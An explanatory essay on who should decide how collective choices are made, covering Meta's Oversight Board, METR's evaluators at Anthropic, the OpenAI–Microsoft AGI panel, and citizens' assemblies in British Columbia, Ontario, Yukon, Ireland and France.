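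The Board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. But in a group of rulings in April, it said Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure. GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* notes that the Board urged the company to assess the "potential adverse effects" of the changes. The Board could still order Meta to remove or restore the posts in those cases, but it could not bring back the old rules.

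Meta can therefore obey every ruling and still decide most of what billions of users see. Even an independent Board would have had no vote on the January changes. The Board judges posts against human rights standards as well as Meta's rules, which gives it some protection if Meta rewrites those rules to suit itself. But a ruling on one post has limited effect, and Dawn reported that the Board acknowledged frustrations when it reviewed its first five years.

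The equivalent for a value-aggregation procedure would be a panel that can veto any single answer an AI gives but can't stop the developer from changing how the AI weighs people's preferences. An advisory panel that saw the weights before the developer adopted them might achieve more.

### Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

The usual case for giving experts power, as opposed to just asking for their advice, runs roughly as follows:

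1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.

2. A few people know better than everyone else which answers those are.

3. So those few people have the right to decide.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts the first two steps but says the third doesn't follow. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dietitian may know what Fred should eat without having any right to make him eat it.

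Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are, so no group of them can meet this requirement, even if it would decide well. He adds that any criterion for choosing experts may also select for a hidden bias. For example, if educated people got more votes, the results might reflect the outlook of the social groups who get the most education, and that bias might be hard to identify and correct.

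The main reply is that reasonable people might consent to the authority of experts. They already let surgeons and pilots make decisions they couldn't make well themselves. If a panel had a good record and stayed within its subject, refusing it any authority could look more unreasonable than accepting it. One could also argue that majority rule fails Estlund's test, since some reasonable people object to it. He answers that majority rule needs less justification because it does not require anyone to accept that a fellow citizen is wiser than they are.

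Estlund's own theory partly supports this reply. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge of helping the injured after a crash. He argues that a passenger who refuses to follow her instructions is still bound by them, because it would be wrong to withhold consent. Perhaps a panel of experts could gain authority in the same way during an emergency. But everyone on the plane wants the injured to survive, and the attendant's authority ends when help arrives. A panel choosing whose values an AI should follow would have neither an agreed goal nor a clear end to its authority.

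The reply works best where experts judge facts for people who share a goal. Whether aducanumab slows decline is mostly a question of this kind, but knowledge of clinical trials gives an adviser no special standing to decide whether a small chance of slower decline is worth the side effects and the cost. Estlund's objection has limited force against the FDA's committees, because they only advise the agency, and its authority comes from laws that an elected Congress can change. Meta's users have consented to its terms, but many would find it hard to leave without losing touch with people they know, and they had no say in who joined the Board.

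In the water example, engineers could determine whether policy C would supply each household, but they have no similar expertise about how much the farmers' losses should count against the villagers' needs.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic can't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors, but METR can examine that information and publish conclusions.

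Anthropic can't veto the reports of the six-member METR team, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic may require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR can inspect Anthropic's models but has no veto over them. If it found a model dangerous, it could say so publicly but could not stop Anthropic from training or releasing it. The warning could still matter a great deal if customers, employees or governments acted on it, as Medicare did after the aducanumab vote.

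*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the team's access was announced, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. The later promise not to veto reports answers part of this criticism, but the access still depends on Anthropic's permission.

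Social ties are harder to deal with than stock. A drug committee member can sell shares or sit out a meeting, but people who understand advanced AI well enough to inspect it will often know the people who build it, and they can't easily end those friendships. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which is a reasonable minimum.

Evaluators also need money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no settled funding model, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. A trust like the Oversight Board's would stop a company from withdrawing money after a bad report, but it would not guarantee evaluators access to the next model.

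### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to give an independent expert panel a narrow but potentially valuable veto. OpenAI announced that the panel would have to verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

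A great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology until then, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that an earlier agreement reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. A profit target is easier to check than a definition, but it measures something different. A panel could apply the definition more sensibly, though its members would have had to decide what "most" valuable work means while two very large companies waited for the result.

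The panel could have prevented a false declaration of AGI, but it could not have raised the question itself. If OpenAI had built an AGI and said nothing, the experts would have had nothing to verify.

The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) says Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive and runs through 2032, and that OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison takes the new wording to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are probably right, since the payments and licence OpenAI described no longer depend on AGI.

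In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and ended a briefing on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. His remark therefore might not have triggered a review even under the October terms. By the time he spoke, the two companies had apparently agreed to remove the panel's job, without needing permission from the experts or anyone else.

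## Citizens choosing a voting rule: British Columbia's assembly

In 2004, 160 residents of the Canadian province of British Columbia spent eleven months choosing an electoral system, which is a value-aggregation procedure because it turns a whole province's votes into a single legislature. A lottery selected the residents, whereas a governor had appointed Oregon's commissioners and an Attorney General had chosen Kenneth Feinberg. The residents could recommend any electoral system within limits the government set. The province's voters could then reject the recommendation in a referendum and keep the existing system.

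That system was first-past-the-post, in which each district elects the candidate with the most votes. In 1996 it gave the New Democratic Party a majority of seats, although the Liberals had won more votes. In 2001 it gave the Liberals 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. Their leader, Gordon Campbell, had promised a citizens' assembly after the 1996 election, and he kept the promise after the 2001 election, even though the system had just benefited his party.

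### From 23,034 letters to 160 members

The province's election office drew names at random from the list of voters, balanced by age and sex. According to the assembly's final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2004), staff sent 23,034 letters, 1,715 people replied that they were interested, and 964 came to a meeting and entered the final draw. Staff then drew one man and one woman for each of the 79 districts. This draw produced no Indigenous members, so the government let the assembly add two, drawn from the Indigenous people who had come to the meetings.

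The lottery therefore chose among volunteers. For *But is it For Real?*, Lang (2007) watched the assembly for 18 months and interviewed about a third of its members. The members were somewhat better educated than other British Columbians and more active in church and community groups, and many told her they liked learning. Visible minorities made up 11% of the members but 22% of the province's population. Elected officials and paid party staff could not join, which kept out the people with the most to gain from a particular system.

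### Lectures and hearings

From January to March 2004, the members met for six weekends in Vancouver. Two political scientists, Ken Carty and Campbell Sharman, lectured on five families of electoral systems, and graduate students led small discussion groups after each lecture. Members received $150 a day, and the whole project cost $5.5 million.

In May and June, groups of members held 50 public hearings around the province. About 3,000 people came, and the assembly also received 1,603 written submissions. Most of those who spoke or wrote wanted a change, and they mentioned mixed member proportional (MMP) most often. Under MMP, people vote once for a local representative and once for a party, and extra seats filled from party lists bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote.

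The assembly later chose a different system, although its members acknowledged in debate that MMP had been the favourite at the hearings. They had two reasons to discount this. First, the Green Party and its allies had organised many of the submissions, and Lang found that members were annoyed when presenters couldn't answer detailed questions about the system they were promoting. Second, the members had come to know far more than most of their audience. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French, 2012) quotes research in which fewer than a third of members rated the hearings "very informative".

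French thinks this undermines the assembly's claim to speak for ordinary people. After months of study, its members listened to the public much as legislators and regulators do, politely and from a position of greater knowledge. Defenders can answer that the members were supposed to change. Such an assembly is close to an extrapolation procedure carried out on real people, because it shows what some citizens want once they know more and have thought longer. But as with every such procedure, the result may depend on who does the teaching and how.

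### Three criteria, two systems, three votes

The members met again for six weekends from September. They first chose three criteria: each party's share of seats should match its share of votes, each area should have effective local representatives, and voters should have more choice among candidates. Every discussion group ranked strong majority government, the main argument for the existing system, last.

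Two of the five families, MMP and the single transferable vote (STV), seemed to satisfy all three criteria. Under STV, each district elects several representatives, and voters number the candidates in order of preference. The assembly's *Technical Report* (British Columbia Citizens’ Assembly on Electoral Reform) describes how the votes are counted. To win a seat, a candidate must reach a quota. With 100 ballots and three seats, the quota is 26, the smallest number that no more than three candidates can reach. If Ana gets 40 first preferences, she wins with 14 votes to spare, so each of her 40 ballots passes to the next name on it, worth 0.35 of a vote (14/40). If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots move to their next names.

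The more seats a district has, the smaller the share of the vote a party needs to be sure of winning one. A party needs just over a third of the vote in a two-seat district, but just over an eighth in a seven-seat district. The assembly proposed districts of four to seven members around the cities and two or three in the thinly populated north, where districts with more members would have covered enormous areas. It gave up some proportionality in the north to keep representation local.

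The members designed a version of each system for the province and then voted by secret ballot:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which would serve the province better, STV or MMP? | STV 123, MMP 31 |
| Keep first-past-the-post? | Yes 11, No 142 |
| Recommend STV to the voters? | Yes 146, No 7 |

STV clearly beat each of its two rivals, so the order of these votes probably made no difference, but the choice of shortlist could have. The *Record of Proceedings of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (British Columbia Citizens’ Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2004) reports that at the second September weekend, somebody remarked that members were spending too much time on STV and MMP and not enough on systems where people vote only for party lists.

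### Did the staff steer the choice?

Ratner raises more serious doubts in *The BC Citizens' Assembly*. He sat in on the meetings and later interviewed 53 of the members by telephone. By his account, Carty narrowed the five families to two, though Lang says staff and members made this decision together. When Carty offered a list of eight possible criteria, the groups almost always picked the first three. The members had already named much the same three values in a public statement in March, so the order of the list may not explain their choice. If the staff influenced the criteria, they probably did it earlier, through the lectures, the first of which was called "Our Adversarial Political System".

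The treatment of MMP is harder to defend. The staff suggested designing STV first because it needed only about five decisions, while MMP needed 15 or 16. The members finished STV in a weekend and went home pleased. They then got stuck on MMP, and those in the group Ratner observed were soon nostalgic for STV. The assembly voted with several parts of MMP undecided, on the understanding that members would settle them if MMP won. The chair, Jack Blaney, later said the process would have been flawless "if MMP had been entirely fleshed out".

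The government's instructions also hurt MMP. The members understood that they had to keep the legislature at 79 seats. Their draft of MMP gave 40% of the seats to party lists, which would have left about 47 local districts, each two-thirds larger on average than before. STV's districts would have been larger still, but residents would have had several representatives to turn to.

Some of MMP's difficulty was real, since voters and legislators would also have to deal with its complexity. Staff or other experts who wanted to control the result would probably not have aimed for STV. Lang notes that several Canadian expert panels had recommended MMP, and that many politicians disliked STV because it weakens parties. The members also overruled the staff on smaller matters, including the name of the new system and the wording of the report. Nearly all those Ratner interviewed praised the staff's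 integrity, although people who have been steered skilfully may not notice it. Having half the groups design MMP first would have been a simple check.

French reports that Patrick Fournier and colleagues, in a later book on the Canadian and Dutch assemblies, found no perceptible bias in how staff presented the options but accepted that the teachers must have had some influence. Two of the book's five authors, Carty and Jonathan Rose, had directed the teaching in British Columbia and Ontario. Lang and Ratner did not work for the assembly, so their observations deserve more weight on this question, though the book's data may be sound. The book also found that taking part left members better informed and more interested in politics, but did not otherwise make them better citizens.

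### 57.7%, then 39.1%

The referendum took place with the provincial election of 17 May 2005. To pass, STV needed 60% of the vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote. If about 39,000 of the 1.7 million voters had switched from no to yes, it would have passed.

Carty had told the members that the government would have to introduce legislation if STV reached the 60% threshold, but could also do so if it fell short. Instead, the government held a second referendum in 2009, this time with public money for both campaigns. Support fell to 39.1%. Support was about as low in a third referendum, held in 2018 on proportional representation in general.

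The first result is surprising because, in polls three weeks and three days before the 2005 vote, two-thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about the referendum. One explanation, which French takes from survey research by Fred Cutler and colleagues, is that voters relied on the assembly instead of studying the question themselves. Some voters who distrusted elites were won over when they learned that the members were people like them. A smaller group wanted to know that the members had become competent. Surveys during the campaign did find that people who knew something about the assembly were more likely to vote for STV.

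If this fully explained the 2005 result, STV should have done well again in 2009, when the ballot still named the assembly as its source. Voters might have forgotten the assembly by then. They might also have forgotten the 1996 and 2001 elections, which had made first-past-the-post look absurd. If that is why support fell, the assembly deserves less of the credit for 2005. The question had also changed, from whether to adopt the assembly's system to which of two named systems the province should use.

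Fournier and colleagues blame voters' lack of information. In their simulation, the assemblies' proposals would have done much better if all voters had been as well informed as the best-informed minority. French objects that people who already dislike an electoral system are more likely to read about its replacement, so the knowledge may not have caused the support. The second referendum gives no sign that a better-funded debate helps an assembly's proposal, at least when the other side is funded too, though it doesn't settle the question.

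### Ontario chooses differently

Ontario copied British Columbia's design in 2006. Its assembly had 104 members, selected in much the same way, and went through the same phases of learning, hearings and deliberation. In 2007 it recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) by 94 votes to 8. Ontario's government set the same double threshold for the referendum, and only 36.8% of voters supported the proposal.

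The two assemblies were similar and were asked nearly the same question, but they gave different answers, each by a large margin. Fournier and colleagues attribute the difference to the objectives the members valued. French thinks the difference is a problem for the theory behind such assemblies, that the public should accept a result because any other group of citizens would have reached it after the same preparation. He doubts that every possible assembly in British Columbia would have chosen STV and every one in Ontario MMP.

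There is some evidence that local values may have led the assembly to choose STV. Many people at British Columbia's hearings were angry at political parties, and a few wanted to ban them. STV lets voters choose among a party's candidates and gives independents a chance, while MMP normally gives parties more control over who gets in. Assembly members from the province's vast, sparsely populated north also argued hard for local representation. However, the public at the hearings mostly asked for MMP.

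The margins are weaker evidence against arbitrariness than they seem. If 154 people drawn from an evenly split population voted independently, a result of 123 to 31 would be almost impossible. But these people had spent most of a year hearing the same lectures and persuading one another, so their votes were not independent. The lopsided vote shows that this assembly had made up its mind, but not that a second one would have decided the same way. For predicting a second assembly's choice, each assembly may be closer to a single observation than to 154.

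Either province could have tested this by running two assemblies side by side with different teachers, but neither did. With only one assembly in each province, nobody can separate the effects of local values, teachers, instructions and luck. Local values probably explain part of the difference, but they may not explain all of it.

### Yukon's plebiscite

A third assembly met in the Canadian territory of Yukon. It had 38 members representing all the districts, according to Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite*. Its report, which reached the legislature in October 2024 (Government of Yukon, *Plebiscite on electoral reform to be held with next territorial election*), recommended a ranked ballot. CTV News' *Yukon to hold plebiscite on ranked ballot voting* identifies the system as the alternative vote. This system is not proportional. Each district still elects one person, but voters rank the candidates,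 and the weakest drop out until somebody has a majority.

Jonathan Rose was the academic director of Yukon's assembly, according to Queen's University's *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote* (2025). He had held the same role in Ontario, where the members chose MMP. The two assemblies chose different systems under the same academic director, which is modest evidence that the teacher doesn't determine the answer.

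All three assemblies agreed on getting rid of first-past-the-post. They may have been right, but Ratner suggests another possible explanation: people who have given up a year of weekends want something to show for it, and recommending no change doesn't feel like an achievement. If so, any assembly that a government convenes to consider a change will lean towards recommending one. British Columbia's members tried to guard against this by agreeing to recommend a new system only if it was demonstrably better.

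On 3 November 2025, 56.1% of voters in Yukon's plebiscite supported the ranked ballot. That is close to British Columbia's result in 2005, but Yukon set no threshold because the vote was not binding. *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025) quotes the incoming premier, Currie Dixon, who still thought the change was wrong and called the exercise "a waste of money". In April 2026, assembly members wrote to ask him to respect the result of the vote, in which just over half of eligible voters took part (CKRW, 2026). Researchers at Yukon University planned to survey voters on whether they had heard of the assembly and whether it influenced them.

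### Can a voting rule survive a vote on itself?

British Columbia's legislature had the final say on how the province would choose its voting rule, and it unanimously approved the conditions for the referendum. Every legislator had been elected under first-past-the-post, so people who had won under the existing rule decided how hard it would be to replace.

One way out of the regress is to look for rules that would choose themselves. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* calls a rule inconsistent if people using it to choose among rules would pick a different one. First-past-the-post failed this test in the 2005 referendum. If British Columbia had counted the votes district by district, as it does in an election, first-past-the-post would have lost 77 to 2. The Liberals had won the 2001 election by 77 seats to 2, with almost the same share of the vote as the reform received.

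In 2004, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied the related question of when a group would keep its own voting threshold. In their model, a group of n people repeatedly votes on whether to change something, and a change passes if at least s of them support it. Each person has some probability of favouring a change, knows everyone's probabilities, and wants to get their way as often as possible. The group can also replace s with another threshold if at least s people vote to do so. A threshold s is self-stable if, for every alternative threshold, fewer than s people prefer the alternative to s.

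Suppose a club has three reformers, who each have a 90% chance of favouring any future change, and two conservatives, who each have a 10% chance. These are their chances of getting their way on a given proposal:

| Votes needed for a change | A reformer | A conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 23.9% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 90.7% |

Reformers like a threshold of 2 best. They slightly prefer it to 1 because a change with only one supporter is probably another reformer's idea. Conservatives like 4 best.

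If the club starts with majority rule, a threshold of 3, the three reformers have enough votes to lower it to 2, which they prefer. Two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the two conservatives raise the threshold to 4. It stays there because the reformers need four votes to lower it and have only three. Thresholds of 1 and 5 don't last either, because everybody prefers 2 to 1 and 4 to 5. So 4 is the only self-stable rule for this club.

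A threshold of 4 is not a good rule for the club, because an average of only 2.54 of the five members get their way on each proposal, compared with 3.17 under majority rule. A rule can survive because the people it hurts lack the votes to remove it, so survival is poor evidence that a rule is good. Some other groups have no self-stable threshold and keep changing the rule for as long as they are allowed to. Majority rule does survive by itself if everyone is equally likely to favour a change, whatever that likelihood is.

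Barberà and Jackson's remedy is to use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. If the club decides ordinary matters by 3 votes but needs 4 to change that rule, neither the reformers nor the conservatives can replace majority rule. They prove that no group will replace majority rule if doing so takes a unanimous vote. But a single member can then block a change that everyone else wants.

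British Columbia's 60% requirement has this two-level form, and it kept first-past-the-post in place in 2005. Such a requirement makes a bad voting rule as hard to replace as a good one. It also needs a rule for how it can itself be changed, which could lead to an endless series of rules. Barberà and Jackson avoid this by assuming that changing the higher threshold requires meeting that same threshold.

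## When others can refuse an assembly's result: Ireland and France

British Columbia's assembly sent its recommendation straight to the voters, who could only accept or refuse it. In Ireland and France, politicians could drop or rewrite an assembly's proposals before the final decision. An Irish assembly on abortion got most of what it wanted in 2018, but a later Irish assembly and a French one lost much more of what they had proposed.

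### Ireland votes on abortion

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution as Article 40.3.3, giving the unborn and the pregnant woman an equal right to life. The amendment made abortion illegal in nearly every case, and only another referendum could remove it. In 2016 the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, created a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, with abortion as its first subject.

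Interviewers from the polling company RED C went door to door in randomly chosen areas, filling quotas for age, sex, social class and region. They turned away anyone who campaigned on the assembly's topics, but not people who merely had strong opinions. Members received expenses but no pay. In the assembly's last report, *The Manner in Which Referenda Are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018), Laffoy thought this had probably attracted people with more civic interest than average.

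According to Laffoy's evidence to the Oireachtas (2017), over five weekends the members heard 25 experts, 17 campaigning and representative groups, and the recorded stories of six women affected by the amendment. An advisory group helped Laffoy choose experts for their impartiality, except on ethics, where she invited speakers from both sides. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions. Laffoy added the fifth weekend partly to give members time to rework the ballot paper.

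In April 2017, 92 of the 95 serving members came to vote. Each ballot depended on the one before:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | No, 87% |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | Replace or amend, 56% |
| What should take its place? | A provision explicitly authorising parliament to legislate, 57% |
| Should abortion be lawful without restriction as to reasons? | Yes, 64% |

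Members also approved twelve grounds for abortion. Support ranged from 72% for socio-economic reasons to 99% for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life.

A committee of 21 members of parliament then spent three months on the assembly's report. It voted 14 to 6 for repeal, according to Amnesty International, which campaigned for the change. The assembly had preferred replacing the amendment, but Newstalk's *Oireachtas committee issues report recommending repeal of 8th amendment* reports that the committee thought simple repeal would work better. The committee also voted 12 to 5, with 4 abstentions, to back abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

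The Oireachtas committee rejected two of the assembly's other grounds for abortion. One was socio-economic reasons up to 22 weeks (McNamee and McGrath, 2017, *Oireachtas Committee Calls for Rational and Factual Debate on the Eighth Amendment*). The other was a serious foetal abnormality unlikely to be fatal, which 80% of the assembly had supported. Three committee members declined to sign the result (The Journal, *Repeal simpliciter*).

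The government proposed wording closer to the assembly's than to the committee's. It asked voters to replace the article with "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." In May 2018, 66.4% voted in favour, by 1,429,981 votes to 723,632, on a turnout of 64% (Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*). Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

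In Ireland, 64% of the assembly's members voted for abortion without restriction, and 66% of voters chose to let parliament legislate on abortion at all. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between these figures striking, but the two votes were on different questions. The assembly's first ballot is a better comparison. In that ballot, 87% of members wanted a change, about 20 points more than the public.

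The assembly may not have changed many voters' minds either. In a poll commissioned by Amnesty International in October 2017, seven months before the referendum, about 60% already supported abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Glennon thinks the assembly succeeded partly because a consensus for reform already existed, and partly because it gave politicians a concrete framework to put before the public. That seems right, because politicians had avoided the subject for years, and 99 ordinary people had shown them that a majority could support a specific and fairly liberal law.

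### Seven members who should not have been there

In January 2018, the Citizens' Assembly met to discuss how Ireland should hold referendums. Its staff then randomly checked recruitment and found that seven of the people who had voted were friends or relatives of one RED C recruiter, or people those friends or relatives had suggested. The recruiter had telephoned them instead of knocking on randomly chosen doors. The assembly published RED C's audit and dismissed the seven.

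Laffoy concluded that nobody could now tell what the majority had wanted on four questions. On one of them, whether to spread voting over several days, 51% had been in favour, a lead of about two votes with 87 members present.

The Pro Life Campaign said the affair put a "question mark" over the abortion referendum (Irish Examiner, *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report*). Members of parliament shouted at one another about it in the chamber (The Journal, *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism*). But the seven had attended only the January meeting, nine months after the assembly's abortion vote. Even if they had been there and all voted with the majority, removing them would not have reversed any of the four main results. The closest, at 56%, would have narrowed from roughly 51–41 to 44–41.

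The recruiter seems to have been taking a shortcut rather than trying to rig a vote. RED C was looking for replacements over Christmas and, according to RTÉ, had raised recruiters' pay because the search was late and complicated. The assembly needed replacements because many members had left. Over 18 months, 152 people served on it, but only 61 stayed throughout. Laffoy suggested that future members serve no more than six months.

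The episode does show that someone who wanted to control a close vote in an assembly could do so more easily by approaching the people who conduct the draw than by bribing members. Members are drawn at random, so nobody knows in advance who they will be.

### Voters refuse the government's wording

Ireland's constitution also says that mothers should not have to neglect their "duties in the home" by going out to work. A new assembly on gender equality, with 99 different members, wanted to replace this with gender-neutral language that obliged the state to support care. A parliamentary committee agreed, and proposed that the state should "take reasonable measures to support care within and outside the home and Family". According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the assembly wanted to give carers stronger rights that they could enforce in court.

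The government proposed a much weaker amendment, under which the state would only "strive" to support care, and only care within families. A second amendment would have extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond married couples to people in "other durable relationships". JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) notes that this phrase differed from the committee's recommendation. The law scholar Laura Cahillane told JURIST that opposition parties and many others had warned that the wording was confusing, but that the government had shown little interest in listening.

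On 8 March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. Every parliamentary party except one small conservative party had supported both (International IDEA, *Irish voters reject constitutional changes*, 2024). Turnout was 44%. One of the 39 constituencies voted for the family amendment, and none voted for the care amendment.

Nobody knows whether the assembly's own wording would have passed. VOA describes the "no" voters as a coalition of people angry for different reasons. Some thought the changes went too far, while others thought the care amendment promised carers too little. The opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald, who had supported a "yes" vote, complained that the government "went on a solo run". Stronger wording might have won back disappointed carers, but it might also have alarmed people worried about the cost.

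The government could not tell from the result which part of its text voters disliked, as with a refusal from a sealed judge. Voters also couldn't refuse the government's changes and keep the assembly's proposal, because only the government's version was on the ballot.

Glennon finds other differences from 2018. The abortion assembly had one subject and produced a detailed legal framework, so voters knew roughly what a "yes" would lead to. The gender equality assembly made 45 recommendations on subjects ranging from domestic violence to women in politics, and the government never explained what new help carers would get or which relationships counted as durable.

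### France: "without filter"

In April 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax, French president Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for the Climate. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised in advance that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

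The members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat understood the promise to mean that the government would not reword or adapt what they wrote. They accepted that parliament would still have to consider it. So the promise left parliament its usual power to refuse or amend their text, but seemed to take both powers away from the president.

The members delivered 149 proposals on 21 June 2020, according to CESE, the consultative council that organised the convention. Eight days later, at the Élysée Palace, Macron accepted all but three. He refused a 4% tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and a change to the constitution's preamble saying that people's rights and freedoms must not jeopardise the preservation of the environment. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* records that 76% of members had voted for the preamble change. Macron objected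 that it could put the environment above civil liberties.

These three refusals broke the promise, but Macron made them in public and gave reasons. The government changed far more when it turned the other proposals into law. The political scientist Dimitri Courant found that it had rejected 53% of the convention's recommendations and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact (cited in Germann, Marien and Muradova 2022, *Scaling Up?*).

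The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The convention also wanted to ban advertising for the most polluting products in all media (Réseau Action Climat's *Tableau comparatif* (2021)), but the law mainly banned advertising for fossil fuels. On environmental labels for products, Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) complained that the government's bill made their introduction depend on the results of unspecified trials.

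Any such count depends on what the counter accepts as carrying out a proposal. Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, listed twelve measures that were missing from the 2021 budget bill although the government considered them partly or completely done (Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*). One proposal was to encourage compostable packaging, for which the government pointed to 80 million euros to help towns deal with organic waste. The network had reasons to count strictly, and the government had reasons to count generously. The convention's members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10 at their last meeting, in February 2021.

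Parliament also used its veto. The convention had proposed adding to Article 1 of the constitution that France "guarantees" the preservation of biodiversity and the environment and the fight against climate change, and 85% of its members had voted for this. Macron agreed to hold a referendum on it. Both chambers first had to pass the same text, and the Senate would not accept "guarantees", so the government gave up on the referendum in July 2021. The Senate's refusal did not break the promise, because the convention's members had always expected parliament to have a say.

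In May 2021 Forteza, a member of parliament, asked the environment minister about the promise on behalf of a citizen (*Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, 2021). She renewed the question the following January, and it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022. Macron's promise was political rather than legal, so the convention's members could not ask a court or any other body to enforce it.

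France's experience is not unusual for a climate assembly. Such assemblies can lead to more ambitious policy, "but it's been rare", according to the title of a 2025 study that Pfeffer co-wrote and included in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026).

### Who was steering the French convention?

A governance committee planned the convention's sessions. It was chaired by Laurence Tubiana, who had helped to negotiate the Paris climate agreement, and Thierry Pech, the head of a think tank. Other experts advised the members, and fact-checkers tested claims raised in the discussions. A legal committee turned proposals into draft laws. It consisted of council members who specialised in law, a university lecturer and a senior official from the national audit office (papetetco).

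The legal committee existed because of Macron's promise. If the members had handed over general aims, civil servants would have written the legal text, and the government could have weakened the proposals without openly refusing any. But whoever drafts a law also makes choices. A lawyer who turns "ban advertising for polluting products" into a clause has to suggest how polluting a product must be for the ban to cover it, and 150 people with no legal training may not notice how much the ban's effect depends on that threshold.

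Critics asked whether the proposals were really the members' own. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, examined this question in a 2022 article on what the organisers called "co-construction". They concluded that the organisers and experts had contributed significantly without taking away the members' creativity or freedom to choose. They also found that the convention built a consensus among its members but did not win much support from the wider public.

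The members did not recommend raising the carbon tax, which many economists favour, so they weren't simply repeating expert opinion. But of the 150 proposals that reached the final vote, they rejected only one, a 28-hour working week. They had spent most of their time in five separate groups, on food, housing, transport, work and consumption, so on a typical proposal about 30 members had studied the details and the other 120 had to rely largely on them and on the experts.

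As in British Columbia, nobody ran a second convention with different advisers to see how much they mattered.

### Do people outside accept the result?

Germann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland to test how the public reacts when somebody overrules an assembly, as Macron did and as Irish voters can in a referendum. They first asked participants whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week, replacing most other benefits. Each participant then read a made-up story in which the country decided the opposite of what they wanted.

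The stories varied at random. In a third of them there was no assembly, in a third an assembly agreed with the reader, and in a third it disagreed. Parliament made the final decision in half the stories and a referendum did in the other half. The readers rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. The table shows how many points each feature added:

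| Feature of the story | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, recommendation followed | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Assembly, recommendation overturned | 0.45 | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | 1.49 | 1.17 |

Every participant in the experiment read about a decision that went against them. In the "followed" cases, the assembly had also opposed what they wanted, and in the "overturned" cases it had taken their side. People found defeat easier to accept when a group of ordinary citizens had studied the question and disagreed with them. This is encouraging for assemblies, because it suggests that people can approve of them even when they don't get their way.

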